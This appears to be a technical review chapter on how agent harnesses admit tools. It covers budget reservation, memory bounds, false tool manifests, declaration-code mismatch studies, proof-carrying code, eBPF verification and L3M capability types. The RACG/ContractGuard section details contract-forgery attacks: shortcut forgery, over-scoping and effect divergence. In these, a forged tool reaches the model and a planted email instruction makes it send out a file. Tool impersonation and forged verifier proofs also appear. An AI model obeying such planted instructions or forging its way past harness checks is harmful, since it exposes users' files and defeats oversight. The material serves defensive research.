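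1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible step, the store checks that $5 is within the remaining $8 and sets it aside. If a second $5 request arrives at the same moment, it finds only $3 left and fails.
2. **Admit.** Just before the exporter contacts the service, the store checks that the reservation is still valid and that nobody has withdrawn the budget. It then moves the $5 from reserved to consumed.
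3. **Reconcile.** The harness records what happened. If the connection dropped and it can't tell whether the service sent the report, the $5 stays consumed. The store returns the money only if it can prove that the exporter never contacted the service.

The third step deals with the slow worker. Once the worker has started, a timeout no longer refunds its unit, so the coordinator cannot spend that unit again. Each operation also has an identifier that the store accepts only once, which stops an agent from accidentally repeating an operation. The equivalent for memory is to hold a reservation until the process has ended, even if the harness has already stopped waiting for it.

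Schrock fixes the charge in advance, which suits a service with a known price. When the cost varies, the harness needs to adjust the charge afterward. Agent libOS reserves the maximum an operation could use, then charges the measured amount. If the outcome is unknown and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum.

The procedure works only if everything that draws on the budget uses the same store. Two copies of a harness, each with its own record of the $20, could spend $40 between them. Schrock requires operators without a shared store either to let only one copy use the budget or to describe the limit as per copy. When one agent funds another, the store charges the parent before registering the child's budget, and it doesn't automatically refund the parent if registration fails. The operator still has to trust both the store and the program that contacts the service and reports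 the outcome.

### SkillEffect: working out the memory need before the run

Reservations prevent double counting, but the check can still be wrong if the amount requested is wrong. Wang and Shi built SkillEffect to calculate that amount from the program and its input. It is meant for programs that a model writes while working, which often use more memory than they need. For instance, a program that totals some figures in a large table may load the whole table when it could read a few rows at a time. With one table of two million rows, loading the whole table used 338.6 MiB, while reading a few rows at a time used 69.5 MiB.

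When a model submits a program, SkillEffect tries to match it to one of six kinds of computation that it recognises. An untrusted component proposes a version that uses limited memory. An independent checker then derives its own limited-memory version and memory bound from the original program and input, and rejects the proposal if anything differs. If the program matches none of the six kinds, or more than one, SkillEffect runs nothing and the agent can try another approach.

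The memory bound *U* has four parts:

*U* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + *A* + *s*.

*R*₁ is a fixed 64 MiB for the software that runs the program, and *R*₂ is a fixed 16 MiB for reading and writing. *A* is the working data, which the checker calculates, and *s* is the space for the output. The fixed amounts come from measurements on one platform, so an operator who moves SkillEffect to another has to measure them again.

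SkillEffect then requests a capacity lease, which reserves *U*. It grants the lease only if all active leases still fit within the capacity. It checks and records this in one database transaction, so two programs cannot both take the last free space. The operating system enforces a hard memory cap during the run. SkillEffect releases the output only if it passes a final check and the program never hit the cap.

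In their main test, Wang and Shi gave the checker 60 valid proposals and 500 altered ones, 80 of which understated the memory needed. It accepted all 60 and rejected all 500. They then ran programs for five of the six computations three times each under a 128 MiB cap. All 15 runs stayed within their calculated bounds and produced correct results. For the sixth, which picks the 64 riskiest events from a log of 750,000, the low-memory version used about 16 MiB. The original program needed about 772 MiB, and the operating system killed it every time under the same cap.

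No program exceeded its memory bound, but most bounds were far above actual use. They were all about 80 MiB, while four of the five computations in the main test used less than 15 MiB. On a machine with 1,000 MiB, SkillEffect would admit only 12 such programs at once, although together they would use less than 180 MiB. Almost all of this waste comes from the fixed 80 MiB, which Wang and Shi suggest setting separately for each computation. Spreadsheets used about 72 MiB, much closer to the bound, but checking one took about 42 seconds, as long as running the program.

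Wang and Shi also tested the leases with programs competing for space. Of 84 requests, SkillEffect granted the 36 that fitted and refused the other 48 before they used any memory. Wang and Shi then made programs crash 54 times, across six different stages. SkillEffect recovered the crashed programs' leases, and programs that crashed before their output was due for release exposed none of it.

In a separate study without the checker, the low-memory versions completed all 24 tasks under a 128 MiB cap, while the ordinary versions completed none.

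SkillEffect checks each program just before it runs, so it would complement a check made when a tool joins the list. It covers six computations, which work on tables, spreadsheets, genetic sequences, laboratory cell measurements, large numerical arrays and event logs. All are local, only read their input and give the same result each time. Adding another takes expert work, and the spreadsheet checker alone needed 216 lines of code. Wang and Shi acknowledge that an operator who controls every tool can get the same memory savings more simply by offering only low-memory versions.

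SkillEffect does not cover the exporter because the exporter sends a report to another machine, and SkillEffect cannot hold back or undo a remote action. The harness would still have to reserve the declared 300 MB, or its own estimate, for the exporter and enforce that amount as a hard limit.

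## What fails when a tool declares its behaviour falsely

The operating system enforces a hard limit of 300 MB on the exporter even if the exporter's author made the number up. Most of what a tool declares is not enforced this way. If the exporter's manifest falsely declares that the tool only reads files, and the harness skips a confirmation prompt for that reason, that one entry removes the safeguard.

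### Which guarantees need an honest tool

Some guarantees hold however the tool behaves, because the harness or the operating system establishes them without asking the tool:

| Guarantee | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Every tool on the list comes from an approved publisher | The harness's trust root and a signature check |
| No two tools on the list have the same name | The harness's own list |
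| The exporter never uses more than 300 MB | A memory limit set by the operating system |
| The exporter never contacts a host other than `reports.example.com` | A network filter outside the exporter's process |

A false manifest alone cannot weaken these four guarantees, but they all depend on the trusted base. A thief with a publisher's signing key would pass the publisher check, and a flaw in the network filter would let the exporter reach other hosts.

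A check for duplicate names does not stop an attacker from misleading the model through a tool's description or input schema. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) examines attacks in which a user means one provider's tool and the client picks an attacker's tool instead. The attacker only has to advertise a tool with a suitable name, description or input schema, without touching the genuine server. Shen and colleagues recommend checking for duplicate names and using signed manifests, but a signature helps here only if the harness also knows which publisher the user meant. MCP clients have no mandatory way to tie a request to its intended provider.

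Other guarantees hold only if the declaration is true. In each case, something outside the tool would have to take over the job that the declaration was doing:

| What the tool declares | What can happen if this is false | What would make the guarantee hold anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It only reads | It edits or deletes files | Read-only access to the folder, and credentials that cannot write |
| Its action can be undone | The old version is gone for good | A backup that the harness makes first, or a delay before the action takes effect |
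| It is low risk | The harness skips an approval it should have requested | A risk level that the harness works out from the permissions it enforces |
| Repeating a call is safe | The exporter sends a report twice | A receiving service that accepts each operation's identifier only once |
| It uses only the inputs it lists | Its results depend on something nobody reviewed | A sandbox that supplies only the listed inputs |
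| It does the job in its description | The user gets the wrong result | A precise specification, and a proof or test of the code against it |

Read-only access is easy to enforce for a plugin on the user's own machine. The harness can give a remote server a read-only credential, which protects the user's account from changes, but the server's operator can still keep a copy of everything the server reads.

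Whether an action can be undone depends on the action as well as the tool. A backup can reverse a bad edit to a folder, but nobody can recall a report once another company has received it. To be able to cancel the report, the harness has to hold it in a queue until every other check has passed.

It makes little sense for the harness to rely on a risk label from a tool's author, because the risk depends partly on the agent using the tool, and only the harness can check what that agent has access to. The same exporter is much less dangerous on an agent that can reach only one internal host than on an agent with payroll files and open network access.

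The guarantee in the last row is the hardest to enforce. Confinement can stop a summarising tool from sending email, but it can't make the summaries accurate. Most tools have no specification precise enough to test against, so this guarantee usually still depends on the tool's author.

### A gate that relies on declared effects

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, studied how false declarations affect their earlier system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which hides dangerous tools from the model until the task needs them. RACG relies on declarations being true, as many admission checks do, although it isn't strictly an admission check because it decides again at each step of a task.

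Iyer and Babu call a tool's declaration its contract, but RACG does not enforce it. A contract lists the tool's preconditions *R*, its effects *E*, its cost, its risk level and the authorisations *α* it needs. RACG keeps a set *s* of facts that are true so far, such as "the email text is available". A tool can run when *R* ⊆ *s*. It counts as authorised if its risk level is low or *α* ⊆ *s*.

At each step, RACG does three things:

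1. It finds the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from *s* to the user's goal. A tool above low risk that lacks its authorisation costs extra, in proportion to a setting called *λ*.
2. It takes the first tool in that sequence. If the tool is high risk and lacks its authorisation, RACG hides it and looks for a low-risk tool that would supply the authorisation.
3. It shows the model the tool that it has chosen.

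Withholding a tool is attractive because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Even a model that obeys every planted instruction cannot call a tool that isn't available to it.

Suppose the user wants a summary of an email, every tool costs the same, and the honest contracts are these:

| Tool | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch-email` | Nothing | Email text |
| `summarise` | Email text | Summary |
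| `project-exporter` | Report | Report sent to another machine |

The agent needs only to fetch the email and then summarise it. The exporter contributes nothing to a summary, so RACG never shows it to the model.

An attacker then edits the exporter's contract to list no requirements, a summary as its output and a low risk level. The exporter's code hasn't changed, but according to the contract it now reaches the goal in one step instead of two. RACG therefore selects the exporter and shows it to the model, and an instruction hidden in the email can make the model send out a file.

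### Attacks on the contracts and three defences

Iyer and Babu call that attack shortcut forgery. They tested two other attacks that worked, both of which forge an authorisation, such as a record that the user confirmed a payment:

- **Signed over-scoping.** A harmless tool with a valid signature declares that it produces an authorisation it has no right to grant. Once that tool has run, RACG treats a dangerous tool as authorised.
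- **Effect divergence.** The harmless tool's contract is clean and correctly signed, but its output at runtime includes the authorisation anyway.

The attacker in these tests can change contracts and make tools behave differently from their contracts. The attacker cannot alter the gate or the agent, forge a trusted publisher's signature, or change the attestation, which here is a trusted reference copy of every known tool's contract. Iyer and Babu also assume a worst case in which the agent obeys any planted instruction to call a tool it can see.

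Their defence, ContractGuard, sits between the list of tools and the gate. It has three parts, which they switched on one after another:

1. **Signed origin.** If nobody trusted has signed a contract, ContractGuard uses the attested contract for that tool instead. If it has none, it drops the tool.
2. **Comparison with the attested contract.** ContractGuard compares the preconditions, effects, risk level and required authorisations with the reference copy and restores any that differ.
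3. **Runtime comparison of effects.** After a tool runs, ContractGuard ignores any effect that the contract didn't declare, so a forged authorisation never enters *s*.

The table gives the share of trials in which the agent called the dangerous tool:

| Attack | No defence | Signed origin | Plus attested contract | Plus runtime comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forgery | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
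| Signed over-scoping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Effect divergence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forged authorisation, both declared and at runtime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An attacker who knows which defences are running won't politely choose an attack that they stop. Iyer and Babu therefore also searched for the best attack against each level of defence. Their benchmark has 100 tools, eight of which are high-risk targets. For each target, the attacker has five yes-or-no choices: whether to keep a trusted signer, forge the preconditions, forge the effects, lower the risk level, and remove the required authorisations. The attacker can also forge an authorisation through another tool in four ways (not at all, in its contract, at runtime, or both) and plant the instruction at either of two moments. That makes

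2⁵ × 4 × 2 = 256

alterations per target, or 2,048 for all eight, each tried with three wordings of the planted instruction.

The worst-case attack success rate was 1.00 with no defence, with the first defence alone, and with the first two together. It fell to 0.00 with all three. These figures exclude calls that the agent could properly have made without an attack, which is why one target, a tool for transferring funds, never counted as a success. For the other seven targets, the search against the full defence covered all 256 alterations, so the 0.00 is exact, but it applies only to alterations of these kinds.

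The search also found a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, whose second defence compared only the authorisations that a tool claimed to produce. An attacker could keep a trusted signer and empty the list of authorisations that the target required. Iyer and Babu then extended the comparison to all four fields. If a signature covers the whole contract, as in Metere's design for tool servers, emptying the list would invalidate the signature, so the attack needs a trusted publisher to sign a false contract, whether carelessly or dishonestly.

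Six hosted models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Amazon Nova Premier and Amazon Nova 2 Lite) gave the same results as the simulated agent. Without a defence, shortcut forgery succeeded in all 24 trials on every model, and effect divergence succeeded against seven of the eight targets. With all three defences, neither attack succeeded. RACG chooses the next tool and shows the model only that one, so the models may have had little else to call. The results are therefore better evidence about the gate than about how easily these models follow planted instructions.

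When the contracts described the tools accurately, the agent finished every task at every level of defence, and ContractGuard dropped no legitimate tools. Iyer and Babu didn't measure how much time the checks would add in a real system.

### Why false effects mattered more than false risk labels

In RACG, the risk label is usually not the most valuable thing to forge, because the gate searches for a route to the goal before it checks risk. If the user wants a summary, an exporter that truthfully declares the effect "report sent" is not on any optimal route. Falsely marking it as low risk doesn't change that, so RACG never checks the label.

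For the same reason, operators can't fix the problem by making the gate more cautious. Iyer and Babu raised *λ*, the penalty for unauthorised risk, in steps from 0 to 100, and shortcut forgery succeeded every time.

They also changed individual fields with all the defences off. Forging the effects and preconditions together succeeded every time, but forging either one alone never worked. The tool is useful as a shortcut only if it both claims to produce the summary and can run at once.

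The figures for the risk label are inconsistent. In the results for each type of attack, lowering the risk level alone succeeded in none of 24 trials, and the paper describes this as a general property of the gate. In the results for individual fields, the same change succeeded at a rate of 0.25. Removing the required authorisations alone shows the same discrepancy. The paper doesn't reconcile the figures, but it says relabelling can work if the tool is already on the route to the goal. A rate of 0.25 would correspond to two of the eight targets, so perhaps two of them were already on the route in the tasks used for that comparison. The paper also doesn't explain how forged effects and preconditions got every target past the authorisation check when the risk level stayed high.

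The main conclusion still holds, since falsely declared effects got past the gate far more often than false labels did. But it applies to a gate that checks effects first. A client that automatically approves any tool marked read-only has no earlier check, so an attacker can get a tool approved with a false label alone.

### What ContractGuard takes for granted

ContractGuard needs a correct attested contract for every tool. Iyer and Babu assume these contracts exist and do not build the system that would produce them. If an attacker replaces the attestation, ContractGuard will restore every contract to the attacker's values.

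This is a serious gap for tools that arrive while the agent is running, which may not have been reviewed yet. The paper is also unclear about what ContractGuard would do with a new tool that has a trusted signature but no attested contract. One passage implies that the gate may read the tool's contract, and the next states that ContractGuard drops the tool. Dropping it is safer, but then an agent can add only tools that somebody has already described correctly, and with that description the harness hardly needs the tool's own declaration.

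The benchmark is also symbolic. Its tools only add named facts to a list, so their declared and actual effects are easy to compare. A real exporter could copy saved passwords to another machine and return only "report sent", and the runtime comparison would find no undeclared effect in that output.

ContractGuard checks a tool's effects after the tool has run, so even when the comparison catches something, it is too late to prevent the first harmful act. It can stop a forged authorisation from unlocking the next tool, but it can't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email. Iyer and Babu suggest combining it with controls that act earlier, such as a trial run, a sandbox or a person's confirmation. They also don't cover harm that arises from a chain of individually safe tools.

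### Inputs that a record cannot reveal

A tool can also falsely declare what it reads. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a signed record of an agent's work, detailed enough for someone to replay the work later and get the same result. For each step, the record contains a hash of the inputs and settings the step declared.

Suppose the exporter declares two inputs, the report text and a template, but also reads an exchange rate from a file that its manifest doesn't mention. The program that checks the record recomputes the hash from the two declared inputs and finds that it matches. A month later the rate has changed, and an auditor who replays the export from that record gets a different report, even though the record passed every check.

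No inspection of the record alone can find the missing file, because nothing in the record refers to it. Rhodes and Kang construct a case of this kind to show that the problem is real. They then treat the complete declaration of inputs as an assumption, with its own term in their main result. In simplified form, the chance that an attacker produces a false record that passes the checks is at most

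*ε*(crypto) + *ε*(effects) + *ε*(inputs) + *ε*(clock).

The first term is the chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash, which good cryptography makes negligible. The other three are the chances that an effect goes unrecorded, that a tool uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. Cryptography doesn't reduce them, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them. Their tests covered tampered records and actions that bypassed authorisation, but not undeclared inputs.

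Rhodes and Kang deal with unrecorded effects more successfully. In their design, only one component holds the credentials needed to make lasting changes, and it must record each change before making it. They prove that if nothing else obtains those credentials, a tool cannot make an unrecorded change within the system's boundary, whether or not its author is honest. They have no equivalent result for inputs.

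A harness could catch some undeclared inputs by running the exporter in a sandbox that contains only the declared files. The export would then fail visibly when it tried to read the exchange rate. The sandbox would also have to block undeclared use of the clock, random numbers and network replies, because each can carry information into the program. The clock matters for admission as well as auditing, since a tool that reads the date can behave perfectly during a trial and differently a week later.

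### How often descriptions and code disagree

Several studies from 2026 measured how often published tools differ from their descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93 per cent), and 775 servers (35 per cent) had at least one mismatched tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

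Their checker first collects a tool's description, its main function, and the functions it calls, up to three levels down. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the checker uses a third prompt to decide between them.

With the first question alone, the language model found only 47 per cent of the mismatches in 400 real tools that people had also labelled. With the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. The wording of the question will probably affect the answer this much whenever a language model is used to check tools at admission.

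The 400 tools also suggest that the headline figure is a little low. The checker missed a mismatch in five of the 200 tools it had passed, and wrongly reported one in eight of the 200 it had flagged. If those rates held for all 17,030 tools with a description, about 2,200 of them, or 13 per cent, would have a mismatch. This correction is rough because it extrapolates from only five missed mismatches.

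Some of the mismatches were serious:

| Description | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looked up currency exchange rates |
| Asks the user to approve an order before submitting it to an exchange | Submitted the order at once |
| Converts a PDF on the user's machine | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Added a secret key to the reply |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also changed the file's permissions |

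General security scanners mostly miss such problems. The best of four scanners raised an alert for 50 of the 197 confirmed mismatches among the 400 tools. Shi and colleagues' own checker found 192, but the comparison favours it because they drew the sample from its results.

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered more servers, 10,240 according to Shi and colleagues. They report that it graded how well descriptions matched code on a four-level scale and concentrated on behaviour that descriptions left out. Shi and colleagues also counted descriptions that overstated what the code does, which were the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4 per cent of cases.

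Mismatches seem to be more common in skills than in MCP tools. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in 259 (52 per cent) of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. Two people reviewed each skill independently, and a third settled disagreements. The 52 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 9.93 per cent for MCP tools, because a skill contains many separate claims and a single mismatch is enough to count it. The 35 per cent of servers with at least one mismatch is a closer comparison. ClawHub's most popular skills may also differ from the rest.

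Meng and colleagues added 133 skills from a set built for security testing and counted 442 mismatches across all 633 skills. In 218 cases the skill didn't do something it declared, and in 183 its code contradicted the declaration. Only 41 involved undeclared behaviour, which is the most serious kind for a harness.

The automated checker SkillConsist found 89 per cent of the inconsistent skills, and 87 per cent of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. It was much worse at finding the exact problem, locating only 257 of the 442 mismatches. A harness could use it to choose which skills a person should look at, but that person would often have to find the fault unaided.

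A mismatch in a tool's files may never affect an agent's work. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that examining the files doesn't show whether the agent will reach the inconsistent part or what it will do there. In one of its examples, the documentation requires a diagram layout routine to start from fixed positions and stop after a set number of steps, but the code doesn't match, which is at worst a nuisance for most users.

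Running the tools would answer more questions, but most published servers won't run without further work, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The largest attempt it describes, MCPZoo, used a system of agents to repair servers until they ran, and got 37,288 of 64,611 into a testable state. Studies of how servers behave therefore tend to cover popular or repairable ones, and nobody knows how far their results apply to the rest.

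### Telling error from deceit

None of these counts measures dishonesty. Shi and colleagues include mismatches whatever their cause, and they list several innocent causes, such as code that changed after somebody wrote the description. The Python library for MCP can also cause innocent mismatches, because if a developer supplies no description, it uses the comment at the top of the function, which the programmer may have written for colleagues.

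The pattern of mismatches also looks more like carelessness than fraud. About 8 per cent of servers (183) accounted for 60 per cent of the inconsistent tools, and servers with several mismatches tended to repeat the same kind. Shi and colleagues think shared templates and habits may explain this. A developer with something to hide would be more likely to leave behaviour out than to promise features that don't exist, although a false promise can lead a model to pick the tool.

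Malicious skills don't always have mismatched declarations either. Of the 133 test skills that Meng and colleagues added, 84 were malicious, but the reviewers found mismatches in only 60 of the 133. So at least 24 malicious skills had declarations that matched what they did. An attacker can openly describe a harmful step and rely on nobody reading the description carefully. Mismatches are still a useful warning sign. When Meng and colleagues added the more serious ones to an existing screening method, the share of malicious skills it caught rose from 50 to 63 per cent, and almost all the skills it flagged were still malicious.

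*Exposed by Design* (2026) comes closer to measuring deceit. In July 2026 its scanner tested 414 internet-reachable MCP servers and flagged 47 for tool poisoning. However, a flag doesn't prove intent, and a poisoned description can still match the code.

A developer's motive for declaring a tool's behaviour falsely makes no difference to the damage. The PDF converter sends the user's file to an outside service whether its developer forgot to mention the upload or concealed it, so the harness should refuse it in both cases. After a refusal, a careless developer who hears about the mismatch will probably correct the description or remove the upload, but a dishonest one can run the same checker privately and keep rewriting the tool until it passes.

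## Verifying the code before it runs

Letting a developer rewrite a tool until it passes is dangerous only if a harmful tool can pass. That can happen when a language model does the checking, but other checkers establish a property of the code itself. If a checker accepts only programs that cannot open a network connection, no tool that passes can open one, however many times the developer rewrote it and whatever its manifest claims.

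Compilers can use types to check code before it runs. A type describes the kind of value a piece of code takes or produces, and a compiler can reject code whose types don't match, such as code that passes text to a function expecting a number. In some languages, types also describe effects, so the compiler can reject a function that reads files when its type doesn't allow that. When the usual types can't express a property, someone can write a mathematical proof that the code has it, and a program can check each step. Either way, a program has checked that part of the manifest against the code, so the harness doesn't have to rely on an unverified claim.

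### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed a way for a computer to run machine code from a source it doesn't trust. He considered signatures too weak for this, because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously, and so may the compilers they write. His method divides the work between the code's producer and its consumer, such as an operating system:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which states what the code may do and under which conditions.
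2. The producer compiles the program, proves that it follows the policy, and ships the proof with the code.
3. The consumer checks the proof. If it is valid, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

Finding a proof can be slow and may need a person's help, but the producer has to do it only once, and checking it is quick.

The proof must be about this particular program, so the producer and the consumer each feed the code into the same kind of generator. The generator produces a logical statement, called the verification condition, that is true only if the code follows the policy. The consumer checks the proof against the condition it generated itself, so it rejects a valid proof of some other statement.

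Necula's main example is a short machine-code function that adds up the integers in a list and may read only valid memory addresses. Its producer must state that one register holds a list and another holds an integer throughout the loop. The verification condition then requires that this is true when the loop starts, that each pass keeps it true, and that the function ends with an integer.

If someone alters the code in transit, the original proof will usually fail. Any altered code that still passes is also safe under the policy. The method therefore needs no signature, although a harness may still use one to identify who wrote a tool that complies with the policy but does the wrong job.

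The consumer still has to trust its proof checker and its policy. A memory-safety policy doesn't control what a program does with data it is allowed to read, so an exporter proven memory-safe could still leak a file. In a paper on extending operating systems, Necula and Lee say the main practical difficulty is producing the proofs.

For some properties, the proof can be very small. According to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), a proof of type safety can consist of type annotations, which the consumer only has to run through a type checker. Java does this when it verifies compiled programs. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) applies the idea to effects. Its runtime checks which outside functions a program imports and loads the program only if none of them can perform input or output. A tool that formats reports could pass this check, but an exporter would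 always fail because it has to perform output.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux has used load-time verification for years. Its eBPF system lets people add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as handling network traffic. An unsafe program could compromise the whole machine, so the kernel examines each one when somebody loads it.

The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's control flow and refuses, for example, programs with unreachable instructions. It then simulates each instruction along every possible path through the program and records what the registers could contain. If a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier marks the result as an ordinary number, which the program can't use as an address.

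The author doesn't supply a proof, so the kernel does all the work. To keep that work manageable, the verifier tracks only rough facts about each value, and it refuses some safe programs as a result. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and can take up at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends no later than

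*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The verifier stores a separate range for each value but does not track how the values relate. It records that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

When a verifier rejects safe code, developers have to rewrite it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes in which developers had worked around such rejections. In 27 of them, developers split a large program into smaller ones to stay within the verifier's internal limits.

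Compiler settings can also cause a refusal. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct three-line program that the verifier refuses when the developer compiles it without optimisation. The error message shows the instruction where verification stopped, but the problem may have started earlier, and the developer has to trace it by hand.

*BeePL* (2025) cites research and security reports showing that the verifier has also accepted unsafe programs, and notes that nobody has written a formal specification of what it should accept.

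Two projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework and Proof-Carrying BPF, use proofs for the cases that the verifier can't settle. Let *P* be the conditions under which the program reaches a certain write, and *C* the condition that the write stays inside the buffer. The kernel forms the statement

*P* ∧ ¬*C*,

which means that the program reaches the write and the write goes out of bounds. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that this can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The two projects have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to refuse.

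The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the eBPF Certificate Framework's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. For instance, it accepted some proof steps without checking them. The researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the dangerous case is impossible. Keel still relies on the verifier to generate the right statement to prove and on the C compiler to translate Keel correctly.

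A harness that checks proofs would face the same risk. It would no longer have to trust each tool's author, but one bug in its checker could let in any number of harmful tools.

### L3M: grants, tokens and effect classes

L3M, the Amazon harness that limits how much budget a parent agent can lend, also uses types to check tools that agents write for themselves. The harness and these tools are both written in Lean, so one compiler can check them all. Eisenach and colleagues assume an attacker has planted text that completely controls the model's choices, and they try to limit what the model can then do.

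A person writes the first agent's grant, which has separate entries for permissions such as Git, network and shell access. An agent can start other agents but cannot write its own grant, and a child's grant must fit within its parent's. If a request exceeds the parent's grant, the harness refuses it instead of trimming it.

When an agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. Code must supply the right token to perform an operation, and only the module that defines a kind of token can create one. A token also contains limits. The file token lists the folders an agent may write to, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact.

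Effect classes group the operations themselves. A tool can reach the web only through the class `NetEffects`, whose single operation, `fetch`, requires a network token. The classes that a tool uses make up its footprint, and the model sees only tools whose footprints the agent's tokens cover. Four of the classes are:

| Effect class | What it allows | When an agent has it | Can the harness undo it? | Does a token limit it? | Does someone review each call by default? |
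|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `FsReadEffects` | Reading files in the agent's folders | Always | Nothing to undo | Yes | No |
| `FsWriteEffects` | Changing those files | Always | Yes | Yes | No |
| `NetEffects` | Fetching from named hosts | If the grant includes the network | No | Yes | No |
| `ShellEffects` | Running commands in a sandbox without network access | If the grant includes a shell | No | No | Yes |

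L3M works out the last column from the two before it. A call needs no review if the harness can undo its effects or if tokens limit them in advance. A tool's author may ask for stricter treatment but not milder. L3M refuses to start if a tool's effects are declared easier to undo than its effect classes allow. Some unreviewed calls can still do harm. Nobody can take back a web request, for example, and L3M allows it only because a person has already approved the host.

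When a call needs review, a second model examines it and may suggest a safer way to do the same job. A person decides only if the two models still disagree.

### Three checks on a program that an agent writes

Suppose an agent often searches the alder folder for unfinished reports. Instead of reading every file through the model each time, it can write the search once as a Lean program and save it. The next time the agent starts, L3M offers the program as a tool if it passes these checks:

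1. **Restricted form.** The file must contain a single expression and may not use certain features, such as tactics, which are commands that build proofs during compilation. L3M checks this before Lean fully processes the file, because processing can itself run code and a later refusal couldn't undo what that code had done. L3M also checks everything the expression relies on. The program can't create tokens, reach the operating system directly, or use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
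2. **Type.** The program lists its footprint, and the compiler checks the code against that list. The code can use only the classes it lists, out of 11 that are open to such programs.
3. **Permitted surface.** Every class in the footprint must be one that L3M admits for agent-written programs, and the agent's tokens must cover it.

Most admission systems lack the second check, which compares the declaration with the code. The third check is a form of the subset rule, which compares a declaration with a grant.

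An admitted program receives tokens from the agent's grant but never the grant itself, and it cannot call the model or run a shell. It can start child agents if its author could, within the same limits. A plugin in L3M is a bundle of such programs, and if one fails a check, L3M refuses the whole plugin.

### Why an undeclared fetch does not compile

Suppose an agent writes an exporter that adds the current exchange rate to a report. It gets the rate from a website but lists only file reading in its footprint. In simplified form, the program is:

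```lean
footprint := ["FsReadEffects"]

run := do
  let report ← readFile fileToken "summary.txt"
  let rate ← fetch netToken "https://rates.example.com"
  return report ++ rate
```

Lean requires the body of the program to have the type

`Confined footprint m String`.

`String` means the program returns text. `m` stands for the environment that will carry out the effects, and the program has to work whichever environment that is. `Confined` provides the operations of an effect class only if the footprint lists that class.

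The compiler can find a suitable `readFile` because the footprint lists `FsReadEffects`, but it can't find a suitable `fetch` because the footprint doesn't list `NetEffects`. Compilation fails, so none of the program runs, including the harmless line that reads the report.

The program can't get around this by using Lean's ordinary input and output functions, because they work only in `IO`, Lean's own environment for such operations, and the program has to work with any `m`. The check on restricted form also blocks the functions that would connect the two.

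A false footprint declaration causes a compiler error. If the agent adds `NetEffects` to the footprint, the program compiles, and L3M then checks whether the agent has a network token. If it doesn't, the tool never appears on the agent's list.

The type determines only whether the program may use the network. The allowed hosts are data inside the token, so L3M has to check each address against them while the program runs. The type also doesn't track what a request contains, so a program that may read files and contact `rates.example.com` could put part of a confidential report into the web address it requests. Eisenach and colleagues have designed a way to measure and limit how much private information leaves an agent, but the current version doesn't include it.

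### What the plugin theorem proves

L3M has a theorem about plugins, but it covers less than the type check might suggest. Let *n* be a plugin's name, *D* its declared footprint, *N* the set of allowed names and *A* the set of admitted effect classes. The theorem states that if L3M accepts the plugin, then

*n* ∈ *N* and *D* ⊆ *A*.

A harness that read only manifests could prove the same thing about itself. To show that a plugin stays within its limits, one also needs to know what its code can do. If *B* is the set of effects that the code can actually have, the full claim is

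*B* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *A*.

The theorem covers only *D* ⊆ *A*. Eisenach and colleagues say explicitly that it is a result about admission and does not prove what an arbitrary plugin does. The other half, *B* ⊆ *D*, depends on the type check, the restricted form and the rest of the harness working together. The support for L3M's claims varies:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An accepted program contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax | Proof |
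| Everything that an accepted program names directly is on the approved list | Proof |
| L3M creates a token only if the grant allows it | Proof |
| Other code cannot forge a token | An automatic check in every build |
| All the checks together confine a malicious program | An argument from the design, plus tests |
| Malicious source code cannot affect the machine while L3M loads it | No proof |

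The last row matters because the harness has to process a program before it can finish checking it. Someone who found a bug in Lean's compiler might be able to use it to attack the machine before L3M refuses the program.

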